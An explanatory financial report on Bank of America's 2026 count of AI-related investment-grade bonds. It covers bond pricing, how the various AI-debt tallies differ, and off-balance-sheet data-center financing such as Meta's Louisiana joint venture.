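# Bank of America's count of $309 billion in AI investment-grade bonds in 2026, and how such debt can hurt stock investors

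## What was counted, and what was argued from it

Technology companies pay for most of their AI data centers and chips before the computing power brings in income. The biggest of these companies borrowed little for this until 2025, when they began to borrow heavily. In August 2026, Bank of America Global Research counted $456 billion that companies had raised for AI since January in the public market, where they sell securities widely to investors instead of negotiating loans in private. Of that, $309 billion was investment-grade debt, meaning bonds from issuers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. In all of 2025, companies had raised $136 billion for AI through such bonds.

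The figures appeared on 20 August in Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem for the Stock Market* (2026), which the Indian business newspaper Mint also carried. The article opens with the claim that "the burden of debt can hurt stock investors, too". This claim needs an argument, because shareholders have not lent the company money and seem to benefit when it borrows instead of selling new shares, which would leave each existing share with a smaller slice of the profits. Prior (2026), in *AI Debt Surge Threatens To Crowd Out Stock Market*, repeated the bank's figures the next day and conceded this advantage.

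Bank of America supplied only the count in the article. Dow Jones built the argument around it, with help from strategists at other firms. The bank's own published tone was calmer. *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026), published a week later by the bank's think tank, Bank of America Institute, draws on the same research department. It concludes that the buildout can continue, though investors have become choosier about which projects they fund, and that a boom becomes vulnerable when spending runs ahead of the cash flow, use and productivity needed to support it. The paper does not discuss share prices.

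The comparison with 2025 understates the acceleration because it sets less than eight months against twelve. The monthly average for 2026 is at least three and a half times that for 2025. Dow Jones gives neither the count's end date nor a definition of "AI-related", and the missing definition matters more. In July, Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) compared two tallies of the year's fund-raising, which came to nearly $302 billion and $489 billion because the analysts counted different things.

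The $309 billion also measures issuance, the value of new bonds sold during the period. Part of any year's issuance only replaces old bonds that fall due. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers*, Bank of America expected American investment-grade borrowers of every kind to sell a record $2.1 trillion of bonds in 2026, but expected net issuance, after repayments, to be only $750 billion.

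Borrowing continued after August. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) put the debt issued for the AI buildout at more than $680 billion by October, apparently including debt other than investment-grade bonds. Between 29 October and 5 November, four companies raised another $50 billion and €15 billion.

### Bonds, yields and ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares a bond to an IOU. Investors lend the company money, and the company takes on a legal commitment to them. It usually promises to pay a fixed amount of interest each year, called the coupon, and to return the face value on a set date, called the maturity.

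Take a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 5% coupon. The company pays the holder $50 at the end of each year and $1,000 at the end of the tenth. While investors can get 5% on comparable bonds, this one is worth $1,000. Now suppose that comparable bonds start to yield 6%. Nobody will pay $1,000 for $50 a year when the same money buys $60 a year elsewhere, so the price drops until a new buyer earns 6% as well, partly from the coupons and partly from having bought below face value. The new price is the sum of all the payments still to come, each discounted at 6% for every year of waiting:

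50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 50/1.06¹⁰ + 1,000/1.06¹⁰ = 368 + 558 ≈ $926

A rise of one percentage point in yields has cut the bond's price by about 7.4%. If yields had fallen to 4% instead, the price would have risen to $1,081. The SEC devoted a bulletin, *Fixed Income Investments*, to this rule, which applies to US government bonds as well as corporate ones. Prices of longer bonds move more because more of their payments lie far in the future. If the same bond had forty years to run, the one-point rise would cut its price to about $850. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold bonds of up to forty years in August.

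The company still pays $50 a year on the old bond, and a holder who waits ten years still collects everything promised. The higher yield affects the company when it sells its next bond, which now needs a 6% coupon to fetch face value. A borrower with several more years of building ahead will sell many more bonds.

Investors split a corporate bond's yield into two parts. One is the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which they treat as nearly free of default risk. The rest is the spread, which compensates them for the chance that the company defaults and for anything else they dislike about the bond, including a glut of similar ones. Using data from the financial data company LSEG, Dow Jones reported that the largest AI borrowers' bonds due in 2035 had an average yield of 5.7% and a spread of 1.05 percentage points, up from 4.75% and 0.44 points a year earlier. Subtracting the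 spread from the yield leaves a Treasury part of about 4.65%, up from 4.31%. The total yield rose by 0.95 points, close to the one-point move in the worked example. Roughly a third of that rise came from government bond yields and two-thirds from the extra yield investors demand from these companies.

Rating agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. The lowest investment grade is BBB-, which Moody's writes as Baa3. Debt rated below that is called high-yield or "junk", and it pays investors more but carries a higher risk of default, as the SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* explains. Most of the large AI borrowers are rated well above junk, from A to AA, according to IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school.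 The exception is Oracle, the software and cloud company. S&P rated it BBB-, one step above junk, in July 2026, when an Oracle bond due in February 2031 yielded 6.23%, about 1.8 percentage points more than a five-year Treasury, according to the investment site Real Investment Advice.

Dow Jones put defaults at less than 1% of the investment-grade market in 26 years and added that nobody seriously expects Alphabet to default. The worry about shares therefore has to rest on something milder than bankruptcy, at least for the stronger companies.

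### Owning the bond and owning the share

A share is a piece of the company. Its owner has no promised payment or maturity date, and gets a portion of whatever remains after the company has paid its suppliers, staff, lenders and taxes. If an AI project succeeds, that remainder has no upper limit, while the bondholder still collects the same $50. Amanda Lynam, head of credit strategy research at the bank Goldman Sachs (2026), said credit investors watch concentration so closely because they bear the risk of loss without sharing in shareholders' gains.

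In exchange, lenders are repaid before shareholders receive anything. Suppose a failed company owes $40 billion and its assets sell for $50 billion. The creditors recover everything and the shareholders divide the remaining $10 billion. If the assets sell for only $35 billion, the shareholders get nothing and the creditors lose $5 billion. The SEC's *Corporate Bonds* sets out how creditors are ranked too. Holders of senior bonds are paid before holders of junior ones, and banks, suppliers and pensioners may rank equally with some bondholders or above them.

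The ranking matters in good years too, because a company's directors can cut its dividend or stop share buybacks whenever they choose, but the company is in default if it skips an interest payment on its bonds.

### The borrowers and their cash

Much of the debt comes from five companies, known as hyperscalers for the size of their data centers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Dow Jones, estimates that their sites hold 71% of the computing power ever installed for AI. The chipmaker Nvidia has also sold billions of dollars of AI-related investment-grade bonds. Heavy borrowing is new for the five. Bank of America analyst Yuri Seliger calculated that they issued an average of $28 billion a year over the five years before 2025, and then $121 billion in 2025 up to the middle of November, in a note reported by Fortune (2025).

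Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex. It can differ a great deal from profit. When a company buys a chip, the full price comes out of free cash flow at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years the chip will be in use, so only part of it reduces this year's profit. A company can therefore report rising profits during a building program while running short of cash.

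By Moltzen's figures, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow for the quarter was therefore about minus $35 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion. These shortfalls are recent. Earlier in the year, Goldman Sachs' Lynam still described the hyperscalers' operating cash flow as ample compared with their capex, but warned that the two were converging fast.

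Companies with large profits borrow because they want to build sooner than their cash allows, and because income from a new data center arrives three months to two years after the spending, according to what the hyperscalers have told investors. They also start with high ratings and little debt, so lenders charge them low rates. Lynam judged that even somewhat more expensive borrowing would probably still cost less than the returns the companies expect.

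Debt still funds less than half of the hyperscalers' capital spending. Goldman Sachs puts the share covered by bonds at 27% in 2025 and projects that it will rise to about a third in 2026 and peak at 35% in 2027. The rest has to come from the companies' own cash and sales of new shares.

### From the debt to the share price

Dow Jones links the bonds to share prices in three ways. It explains two of them and only implies the third, in the phrase about the burden of debt.

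- Lenders have a claim on a company's money ahead of its owners, so every new bond adds a fixed payment that the company must make before shareholders receive anything.
- Higher yields make the companies' bonds more attractive next to their shares, and Mohit Mittal, a chief investment officer at the bond manager PIMCO, said that an investor earning 7% on bonds would need "at least 10% plus" from shares.
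- The price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bond against default, has tended to rise as the hyperscalers' share valuations fell, which led Manish Kabra, a strategist at the French bank Société Générale, to advise investors to watch that price more closely than earnings per share.

The article also cites unnamed observers who think the supply of AI bonds has contributed to a worldwide fall in bond prices, which lifted the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds to its highest level since 2007. If they are right, AI borrowing also raises the return investors can get from government bonds, so the shares of companies with no part in AI face more competition from bonds too. Prior added that higher interest costs could reduce the profits on which share prices depend.

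Dow Jones uses the size of the five companies to connect them to "the stock market" in its headline. The hyperscalers make up about 20% of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If all five fell by 10% and every other share price stayed the same, the index would lose about 2%. Investors were still buying shares readily when the article appeared, and they had reasons to. About 84% of the firms in the index had beaten Wall Street's forecasts of earnings per share for the second quarter, and Microsoft's net income was up 31% from a year earlier.

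## What the $456 billion and the $309 billion include

No law or accounting rule defines AI debt, so analysts have to build a total from individual bond sales. Bank of America Global Research writes for the bank's clients, and the definitions behind its count do not appear to be public. The late-August paper from Bank of America Institute contains neither the count nor a definition. Dow Jones named only six borrowers, the five hyperscalers and Nvidia. The rest has to be inferred from arithmetic and from how other analysts, some of them at Bank of America, have made similar counts.

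### How analysts build a tally

An analyst counting AI debt first chooses which borrowers to include. The shortest list in common use includes just the hyperscalers, which account for only 40% of AI-related debt by Goldman Sachs' estimate. At the other extreme, the investment platform iCapital (2026) counts bonds from technology, communications, electrical equipment, power generation and utility companies. In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts listed 75 companies with close ties to AI, including Oracle, Apple and the electricity utility Duke Energy, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025).

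The analyst also has to decide which markets count as public. American companies can sell bonds without registering them with the SEC. If they use Rule 144A, large institutions can trade the bonds among themselves much as they trade registered ones. In a Section 4(a)(2) placement, named after a clause in the Securities Act, a company instead negotiates directly with a few investors, who usually keep the bonds. The Federal Reserve includes Rule 144A bonds in its measure of AI debt but leaves out direct placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Bank of America may or may not do the same. The missing private deals can be large. Yahoo Finance Canada's *The $3 Trillion AI Data Center Build-Out Becomes All-Consuming For Debt Markets* put AI borrowing in 2025 at $200 billion or more and called that a likely undercount because so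 many deals are private. Bond tallies also exclude leases and guarantees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported how much seven companies have committed in those forms.

Sometimes a separate company borrows for a project that a hyperscaler will use. *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt to fund* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the $121 billion that Bank of America's Yuri Seliger counted for the hyperscalers in 2025 included $27 billion for Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, although a company set up for that project sold the bonds. The bank seems to have counted loans separately, since AIgazine (2025), describing one of its charts, mentions a $38 billion loan to Oracle that was not part of the bond total.

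A count of dollar bonds alone also leaves out what the hyperscalers now borrow in other currencies. In March 2026, Bank of America expected those currencies to account for about a quarter of the hyperscalers' bonds for the year, according to RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026). Before its August sale, Alphabet alone had raised €9 billion, £5.5 billion, 8.5 billion Canadian dollars and 5.5 billion Australian dollars, in addition to 20 billion US dollars, according to TwentyFour Asset Management.

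The hardest decision is whether a given bond is "for AI". Counting by issuer is simple, since every bond that Alphabet sells counts. But Alphabet also pays for offices, acquisitions and the repayment of old debts, and nobody can tell what the money from a given bond paid for. JPMorgan's list even includes Apple, much of whose debt dates from years when it borrowed to buy back its own shares.

Counting bonds by their stated use works well when a bond finances a single data center, but large companies often tell investors only that they will use the money for general corporate purposes. Even a specific purpose can be hard to classify. RTTNews linked a $54 billion bond sale by Amazon to the company's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If that link is right, some of the money may have bought a stake in another company instead of chips for Amazon's own data centers. Bank of America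 still included the sale in its hyperscaler figures.

The effect of these choices is easiest to see for 2025, a finished year whose public bond sales are all on record:

- Baynes (2026), in *Economics and markets*, a commentary from the fund manager Vanguard, put the five hyperscalers' issuance at $93 billion.
- Goldman Sachs counted $108 billion for the hyperscalers worldwide.
- Bank of America's figure for AI-related investment-grade debt is $136 billion.
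- Morgan Stanley found $170 billion from hyperscalers and adjacent sectors in the US investment-grade market alone, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026).
- Semafor's *Corporate debt issuance nears record highs on AI investment* (2025) attributed 30% of the year's $1.7 trillion in corporate bonds to AI, which comes to about $510 billion. That share included bonds for energy manufacturing.

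The highest of these is more than five times the lowest.

### The largest deals of 2026

A handful of very large bond sales make up most of the money that technology companies raised in the first eight months of 2026.

- **February:** Alphabet and Oracle together issued nearly $60 billion, according to Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026). Quartz (2026) put Alphabet's sales early in the year at about $32 billion, including a 100-year bond in sterling, which would leave Oracle with somewhere between $25 billion and $28 billion.
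- **March:** Amazon sold the $54 billion of bonds that RTTNews linked to OpenAI, in several currencies.
- **April:** Meta sold $25 billion.
- **June:** Nvidia and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, each sold $25 billion, as Farran (2026), in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too*, reported. Nvidia had not sold a bond for five years, according to Fortune (2026).
- **August:** Alphabet returned with a $25 billion sale in ten parts.

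These seven sales add up to roughly $210 billion, or about two-thirds of Bank of America's $309 billion if it counted them all. Sales this large used to be rare. By late October, there had been nine investment-grade sales of $25 billion or more in the American market in 2026, according to Yicai's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录 AI支出激增推动企业加大举债* (2026), a Chinese report. Technology companies made eight of them, and the media company Skydance made the other to fund an acquisition.

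Companies sold shares on a similar scale. SpaceX raised about $86 billion in its initial public offering, and Alphabet raised $84.75 billion from new shares in June. According to iCapital, these two sales made up a quarter of the money companies worldwide raised from shares between January and July. Opening Bell Daily reported that the chipmaker Intel set out in August to sell $15 billion of stock to pay for its factories.

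### What fits into the remaining $147 billion

The $309 billion of investment-grade debt is 68% of the $456 billion total, which Dow Jones rounded to "nearly 70%". The remaining $147 billion must include everything else that companies raised for AI in the public market.

Subtracting the $309 billion in bonds from the $456 billion leaves $147 billion, which is too little to include both SpaceX's and Alphabet's share sales in full. Those sales total about $171 billion, or $24 billion more than the remainder. The remainder must also cover high-yield bonds. White & Case's *US AI-linked issuance brightens in divergent global high yield picture* (2026) put total US high-yield issuance at $155 billion for the first half of the year, and Goldman Sachs attributed about 18% of that market's supply to AI. Together, these figures imply about $28 billion in AI high-yield bonds by the end of June, which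 leaves at most about $119 billion for shares.

So Bank of America must have left out at least part of one sale, more likely SpaceX's. SpaceX became an AI company only in February, when it combined with Musk's AI developer xAI, and it still builds rockets and runs a satellite network. Alphabet announced its share sale as a way "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute", so a definition based on stated use would include the full amount. Counting Alphabet's sale but not SpaceX's leaves about $62 billion, which is enough for the high-yield bonds, Intel's shares and a number of smaller deals. The bank might instead have counted only part of SpaceX's proceeds as AI funding.

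The count is unlikely to have stopped before June, when Alphabet sold its shares, so an early cutoff is probably not the explanation. Morgan Stanley had found only $236 billion of AI-related debt of every kind by 31 May, according to Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. Bank of America's $309 billion is higher even though it covers only investment-grade debt.

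The $456 billion may include no shares. Dow Jones described it as cash from "the public market", which would normally include the stock market, but the article never mentions a share sale. If there were no shares, the remaining $147 billion would be all high-yield bonds, asset-backed bonds and perhaps loans. Because high-yield bonds contribute so little, other debt would have to supply more than $100 billion. Nothing rules this out, but it seems like a lot.

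This uncertainty could change the 68% figure, but companies would still have raised most of the money by borrowing. If the bank had counted both share sales in full, along with $28 billion of high-yield bonds, the total would be at least $508 billion, and investment-grade debt would make up no more than 61% of it. If the bank does not class SpaceX's shares as AI fund-raising, it presumably left the company's $25 billion of bonds out of the $309 billion too.

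Bank of America's 2025 figure may also help show what it counts as AI debt. Edwards reported that Amazon issued a further $15 billion on 17 November 2025, the date of Seliger's note. Adding that to Seliger's $121 billion gives $136 billion, the same amount Bank of America later gave for all AI-related investment-grade debt in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 2025 figure includes only hyperscaler bonds and the bonds for Meta's Louisiana site, not debt from smaller borrowers.

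The 2026 figure almost certainly includes companies other than the hyperscalers. By early August, Goldman Sachs had counted only $194 billion of hyperscaler debt, $115 billion less than Bank of America's total. Nvidia and SpaceX could account for $50 billion of the difference, and the remaining $65 billion would have to come from other technology companies, data-center developers and companies set up for single projects. If the 2026 figure covers a wider range of companies than the 2025 figure, the comparison exaggerates the growth, which is 2.3 times on the published figures. However, the 2026 figure also covers a shorter period, which understates the growth.

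Another estimate suggests that the bank's definition is fairly ordinary. In late August, TwentyFour put investment-grade issuance in the United States at $1.49 trillion so far that year, with technology and AI borrowers accounting for about 19%. Their share is therefore about $283 billion, which is within a tenth of Bank of America's figure. Bonds in foreign currencies could explain the difference. A count that included power companies on a significant scale would have been far higher.

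### Other counts and why they differ

A wider definition of AI bonds produces a larger total but slower growth. iCapital's broad category grew by 61% over the year, while Morgan Stanley's narrower one had quadrupled by the end of May. Hyperscalers and data-center developers alone had sold more than six times as much debt by late October as in the same period of 2025, according to JRJ's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Utilities and telephone companies borrow heavily every year, so including them raises both years' totals and lowers the growth rate. The hyperscalers borrowed an average of only about $35 billion a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Vanguard.

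Bloomberg's late-October count falls between these extremes. *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* (정, 2026) reports in Korean that, by Bloomberg's count, AI-related fund-raising in the global investment-grade market had passed $300 billion, about three times the amount for all of 2025.

| Counted by | Period | Scope | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, in Edwards | 2025, to mid-November | Five hyperscalers, including the bonds for Meta's Louisiana site | $121 billion |
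| Bank of America, in RTTNews | Forecast for 2026, made in March | Hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds in all currencies | $175 billion |
| Bank of America, in Dow Jones | 2026, reported 20 August | AI-related investment-grade debt, definition unpublished | $309 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026, to early August | Hyperscalers worldwide | $194 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026, to early August | All AI-related debt | Nearly $500 billion |
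| TwentyFour | 2026, to late August | AI-related corporate debt | About $350 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in Baltimore Star | Forecast for 2026, made in June | AI-related debt worldwide | Over $570 billion |
| iCapital | 2026, to 31 July | Bonds worldwide, including utilities and communications companies | $1.1 trillion |
| Bloomberg, in 정 | 2026, to late October | AI-related investment-grade debt worldwide | Over $300 billion |
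| Unnamed source, in JRJ | 2026, to late October | Hyperscalers and data-center developers worldwide | Nearly $368 billion |
| Unnamed source, in EconoTimes | 2026, reported 28 November | AI-related debt | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes | 2026, to October | Debt for advanced computing, in public deals and Rule 144A bonds | Over $680 billion |

Bank of America's $309 billion falls between Goldman Sachs' two figures. It includes companies other than the hyperscalers but covers fewer kinds of debt than the $500 billion, which seems to include high-yield bonds, loans to heavily indebted companies and financing for single projects. TwentyFour's $350 billion is much smaller than Goldman Sachs' $500 billion, though it came several weeks later. TwentyFour describes its figure as "corporate debt", so it may exclude project financing.

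Bloomberg must be using a narrower definition than Bank of America. Its total for late October may be no higher than the bank's total for August, even though companies kept borrowing through September and October. Its comparison with 2025 also implies a narrower definition, because a third of $300 billion is about $100 billion, well short of the bank's $136 billion for that year.

Two reports describe the $368 billion figure differently. In late October, JRJ gave it as the total for bonds from hyperscalers and data-center developers, in a passage covering both investment-grade and high-yield issuance. A month later, EconoTimes gave about $368 billion as an estimate of AI-related investment-grade issuance. It seems more likely that someone left out the mention of high-yield bonds than that two analysts arrived at the same number for different things.

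iCapital's $1.1 trillion is the outlier, and its published method explains why. It classifies whole companies by industry and then counts every bond of $50 million or more, except those of financial firms. A utility's bond for replacing old power lines therefore goes in alongside one for connecting a data center. iCapital also tracks share sales and mergers, with a similar classification, and there power and electricity companies make up between a quarter and more than half of the value, depending on the year. Its total for AI-related share sales, $394 billion, is well over twice the entire $147 billion left over in Bank of America's count.

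The Federal Reserve's figure of more than $680 billion is the one Moltzen gave for October. It covers two more months than Bank of America's and many more kinds of debt. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the central bank's report, lists project financing and structured credit, meaning securities backed by pools of loans or other assets, alongside ordinary company bonds. The Federal Reserve also estimates that borrowing for advanced computing rose from under 6% of investment-grade issuance in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Goldman Sachs' share for 2026 is only 18%, but the two percentages have different denominators because the Federal Reserve leaves out financial companies, and banks are among the biggest issuers of investment-grade bonds. EconoTimes warned against treating the $599 billion estimate as part of the $680 billion because their definitions and coverage differ.

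Even counts of the hyperscalers alone differ. Vanguard's total for the five was $132 billion by 31 July, $62 billion less than Goldman Sachs' total a few days later. Alphabet's August sale could explain up to $25 billion of the gap. Vanguard labels its data "U.S. bond issuance", which suggests that it excluded foreign currencies, but Baynes' commentary mentions among the sales a 100-year bond that Alphabet sold in sterling. The big sales by Alphabet, Oracle, Amazon and Meta up to April add up to slightly more than $132 billion, so Vanguard's figure must omit something, most probably some of the foreign-currency bonds.

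### Forecasts that fell behind

The borrowing quickly outgrew Bank of America's predictions. In November 2025, Seliger expected the hyperscalers to sell about $100 billion of bonds in 2026. By March the bank had raised its forecast to $175 billion, 25% above its previous estimate of about $140 billion, mainly because that estimate had not included the Amazon sale. Hyperscalers had already issued $110 billion by then, and the bank expected another $65 billion over the rest of the year: $30 billion from Meta, $20 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Alphabet. Alphabet's August sale alone was larger than the $15 billion the bank had expected from it.

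Goldman Sachs' count passed the $175 billion forecast by early August. Goldman Sachs itself forecast roughly $250 billion for the year, based on its projection that bonds would cover about a third of capital expenditure, so its forecast would rise if companies raised their spending plans. Later estimates for the five companies ranged from $228 billion to $296 billion, according to EconoTimes.

The bank's clients had made a closer forecast than the bank. In Bank of America's December 2025 survey, credit investors expected $210 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2026. In February they raised that to $285 billion, Tiger Brokers reported.

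Forecasts for the wider AI industry differ for the same reasons as the counts. Morgan Stanley predicted about $400 billion of issuance in the US investment-grade market from hyperscalers and related companies, and over $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide. The larger forecast includes other countries and other kinds of debt. In February, Skiba, Sun and Greenwood (2026), of the asset manager RBC BlueBay, expected nearly $500 billion across public and private markets. The Swiss bank UBS forecast $1 trillion across both markets for the whole technology sector, not only AI, according to The DESK's *Origination* (2026).

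### New bonds and total debt

All the amounts so far measure issuance, not debt outstanding. If a company owes $50 billion in January, sells $20 billion of new bonds during the year and repays $5 billion of old ones, its issuance is $20 billion, but in December it owes $65 billion.

In October 2025, JPMorgan's analysts put the outstanding investment-grade bonds of their 75 companies at $1.2 trillion. That was 14% of the bank's index of such bonds, up from 11.5% in 2020, and it made AI the largest segment of the index, ahead of American banks at 11.7%. The $309 billion counts only new bonds, most of which will have added to the debt outstanding, so the smaller figure does not mean that AI debt fell.

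Estimates of the amount outstanding depend just as much on definitions. The Federal Reserve put public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion in October 2026. That was less than JPMorgan's figure from a year earlier, even though companies had since issued hundreds of billions of dollars of new bonds. JPMorgan counted all the investment-grade bonds of companies such as Apple and Duke Energy, whatever the money had paid for, while the Federal Reserve tried to count only borrowing for computing. The Federal Reserve also totaled the debts on the balance sheets of seven technology companies at more than $800 billion in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

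### The bank's own business

Bank of America earns money from the kind of borrowing its researchers count. It is one of the largest arrangers of corporate bond sales in the United States, finding buyers for companies' bonds in return for a fee. It also lends to builders of data centers. Matt McQueen, who oversees the bank's credit business, told Yahoo Finance Canada that financing the buildout would take every available market.

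On 12 August 2026, eight days before the Dow Jones article, Bank of America pledged to deploy $250 billion for American infrastructure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of America pledges US$250B for U.S. infrastructure financing* (2026), the money is for data centers and computing, energy, and basic infrastructure such as transport and natural gas. The pledge covers loans, investments, advice and capital markets services, which normally include arranging bond sales. It runs from 1 January 2026 to 4 July 2027, so a data-center bond that the bank arranged in spring 2026 could count toward both the $250 billion and the $309 billion.

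Other banks that publish such figures are in the same position. Morgan Stanley said in August that it would facilitate about $1.5 trillion of financing for technology and infrastructure over ten years, and JPMorgan launched a plan of the same size in 2025 for industries it considers critical to national security and the economy.

This gives all of them a reason to present AI borrowing as large, normal and likely to continue. There is little sign that this incentive inflated Bank of America's count. The count is close to the share that TwentyFour reported and far below the broadest estimates, and the bank's forecasts for the hyperscalers were too low. The sizes of public bond sales are also on record, so anyone could check most of the $309 billion if the bank published its list of borrowers.

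## Obligations that the bond count leaves out

When Alphabet sells a bond, the debt appears in its accounts and in most tallies of AI borrowing. But a technology company can also use a data center without borrowing to build it. A separate company borrows the money, builds and owns the site, and the technology company signs a contract to rent it for years. For shareholders, the rent is much like interest, because the technology company has to pay it in bad years as well as good ones. The stated total of these rent commitments now exceeds the hyperscalers' debts, though the two are hard to compare.

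### Building on another company's debt

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, analyzed these deals in a short March 2026 paper, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. The paper called them "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work like debt but mostly stay off the technology company's balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. A typical deal has five steps.

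1. The technology company and an investment firm set up a new company, a special purpose vehicle, whose only business is to own the site or the chips. The technology company has to include the vehicle's debts in its own accounts only if it is the "primary beneficiary". As Deep Quarry's *Beyond the hype* explains, that requires both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and a significant exposure to its losses or gains.
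2. Outside investors put in cash as equity and usually take most of the shares. The technology company typically keeps a minority stake, which it records as an investment.
3. The vehicle borrows most of the rest by selling notes privately. The buyers include insurers and private credit funds, which pool investors' money and lend it directly to companies. Banks often add credit lines. This debt goes into the vehicle's accounts.
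4. The technology company signs a long lease, or a contract to buy computing power or electricity. Some purchase contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays whether or not it uses the service. The lenders rely on this money for repayment. Signing adds nothing to the technology company's recorded liabilities, although it has to disclose large commitments in the notes to its accounts.
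5. Sometimes the technology company or a chipmaker guarantees a minimum resale value for the assets. If they turn out to be worth less, the guarantor pays the difference. A tenant that gives such a guarantee records no liability unless it will probably have to pay, according to the research firm New Constructs.

A lease becomes a recorded liability when the owner hands over the finished building or the working chips, which can be years after the signing. Alphabet's annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), lists leases that will start at various dates up to 2031. On the start date, the tenant records the present value of the rent it has committed to pay as a liability, and the right to use the building as an asset of similar size. With a contract to buy a service, the customer usually records no such liability at the start and instead records the cost as the service arrives.

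The size of the liability therefore depends heavily on the length of the lease. At a rent of $1 billion a year and a discount rate of 5%, a twenty-year lease produces a liability of about $12.5 billion, while a four-year lease with options to extend produces one of only $3.5 billion. The tenant leaves out the optional years unless it is reasonably certain to stay. Lenders who need twenty years of rent to be repaid will not like the shorter lease, and a guarantee of the building's value is one way to reassure them.

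Leasing also spares the company's free cash flow during construction, because a tenant subtracts only one year's rent at a time, starting later.

### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta used this method for Hyperion, its data center campus in Richland Parish. In October 2025, it announced that it had moved the project into a joint venture, owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta (Meta, 2025). The partners estimated that the buildings, power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion to develop. That list does not mention chips, which Meta presumably pays for itself. The funds put in about $7 billion of cash at the start. Meta contributed land and half-built structures, and took out about $3 billion.

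Most of the money came from bond investors. Beignet Investor, the holding company that owns the Blue Owl side of the venture, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. PIMCO and a few other investors bought them in a private offering. The bonds raised more than Blue Owl needed for its 80% share of the development cost, which is about $21.6 billion of the roughly $27 billion total. Some of the excess may be meant to pay interest until Meta's rent begins.

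Meta will lease the entire campus once it is finished, initially for four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation, up to a cap. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited the guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) reported that it helped the bonds get an investment-grade rating.

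If Meta leaves after four years, it stops paying rent and the venture has to find another tenant or a buyer. If the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta owes a payment. Meta explained the calculation more fully when it repeated the structure in El Paso, Texas, with the asset manager BlackRock. There, Meta guaranteed a value of about $13 billion, an amount that declines over time, against $12.5 billion of debt. If the guaranteed value fell to $11 billion and the campus was worth $7 billion, Meta would pay up to $4 billion.

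The lenders therefore depend mostly on Meta rather than on the buildings. They could still lose money if Meta left after the sixteenth year, if a loss in Louisiana exceeded the cap, or if the guarantee's conditions were not met. Their worst case is Meta running out of money, because it could then pay neither the rent nor the guarantee.

Meta keeps the venture's debt out of its accounts because it says it is not the primary beneficiary. That claim is hard to judge. Meta manages the construction and the property, will be the only tenant, and bears much of the risk that the campus loses value, but it owns only a fifth of the venture and can leave after four years. Its auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", the term for the most difficult judgments in an audit. The financial publication IFR warned other companies against treating the deal as a reliable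 template, because another auditor could decide a similar case differently. That would immediately move billions of dollars of debt onto a company's balance sheet without changing the cash it had promised to pay.

Bank of America probably included the Louisiana bonds in its $136 billion count for 2025. They are rated investment grade, and the figure matches the sum of Seliger's earlier count, which included them, and Amazon's November sale.

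Without the Louisiana bonds, the 2025 figure would be about $109 billion, and the $309 billion for 2026 would be 2.8 times as large instead of 2.3. That comparison would be fair only if the 2026 figure also left out similar bonds, such as any that financed El Paso. So the count may well include some of these vehicles' debt, though not the leases and guarantees behind it.

### Chips for Anthropic

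The second case involves chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. On 9 June 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading a $35 billion financing, with Blackstone and several banks, to provide computing power for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. The investors' law firm, Milbank (2026), called it the largest private financing ever and said the money would be paid out over several years. Bank of America's count covered the public market, so it almost certainly excludes this deal.

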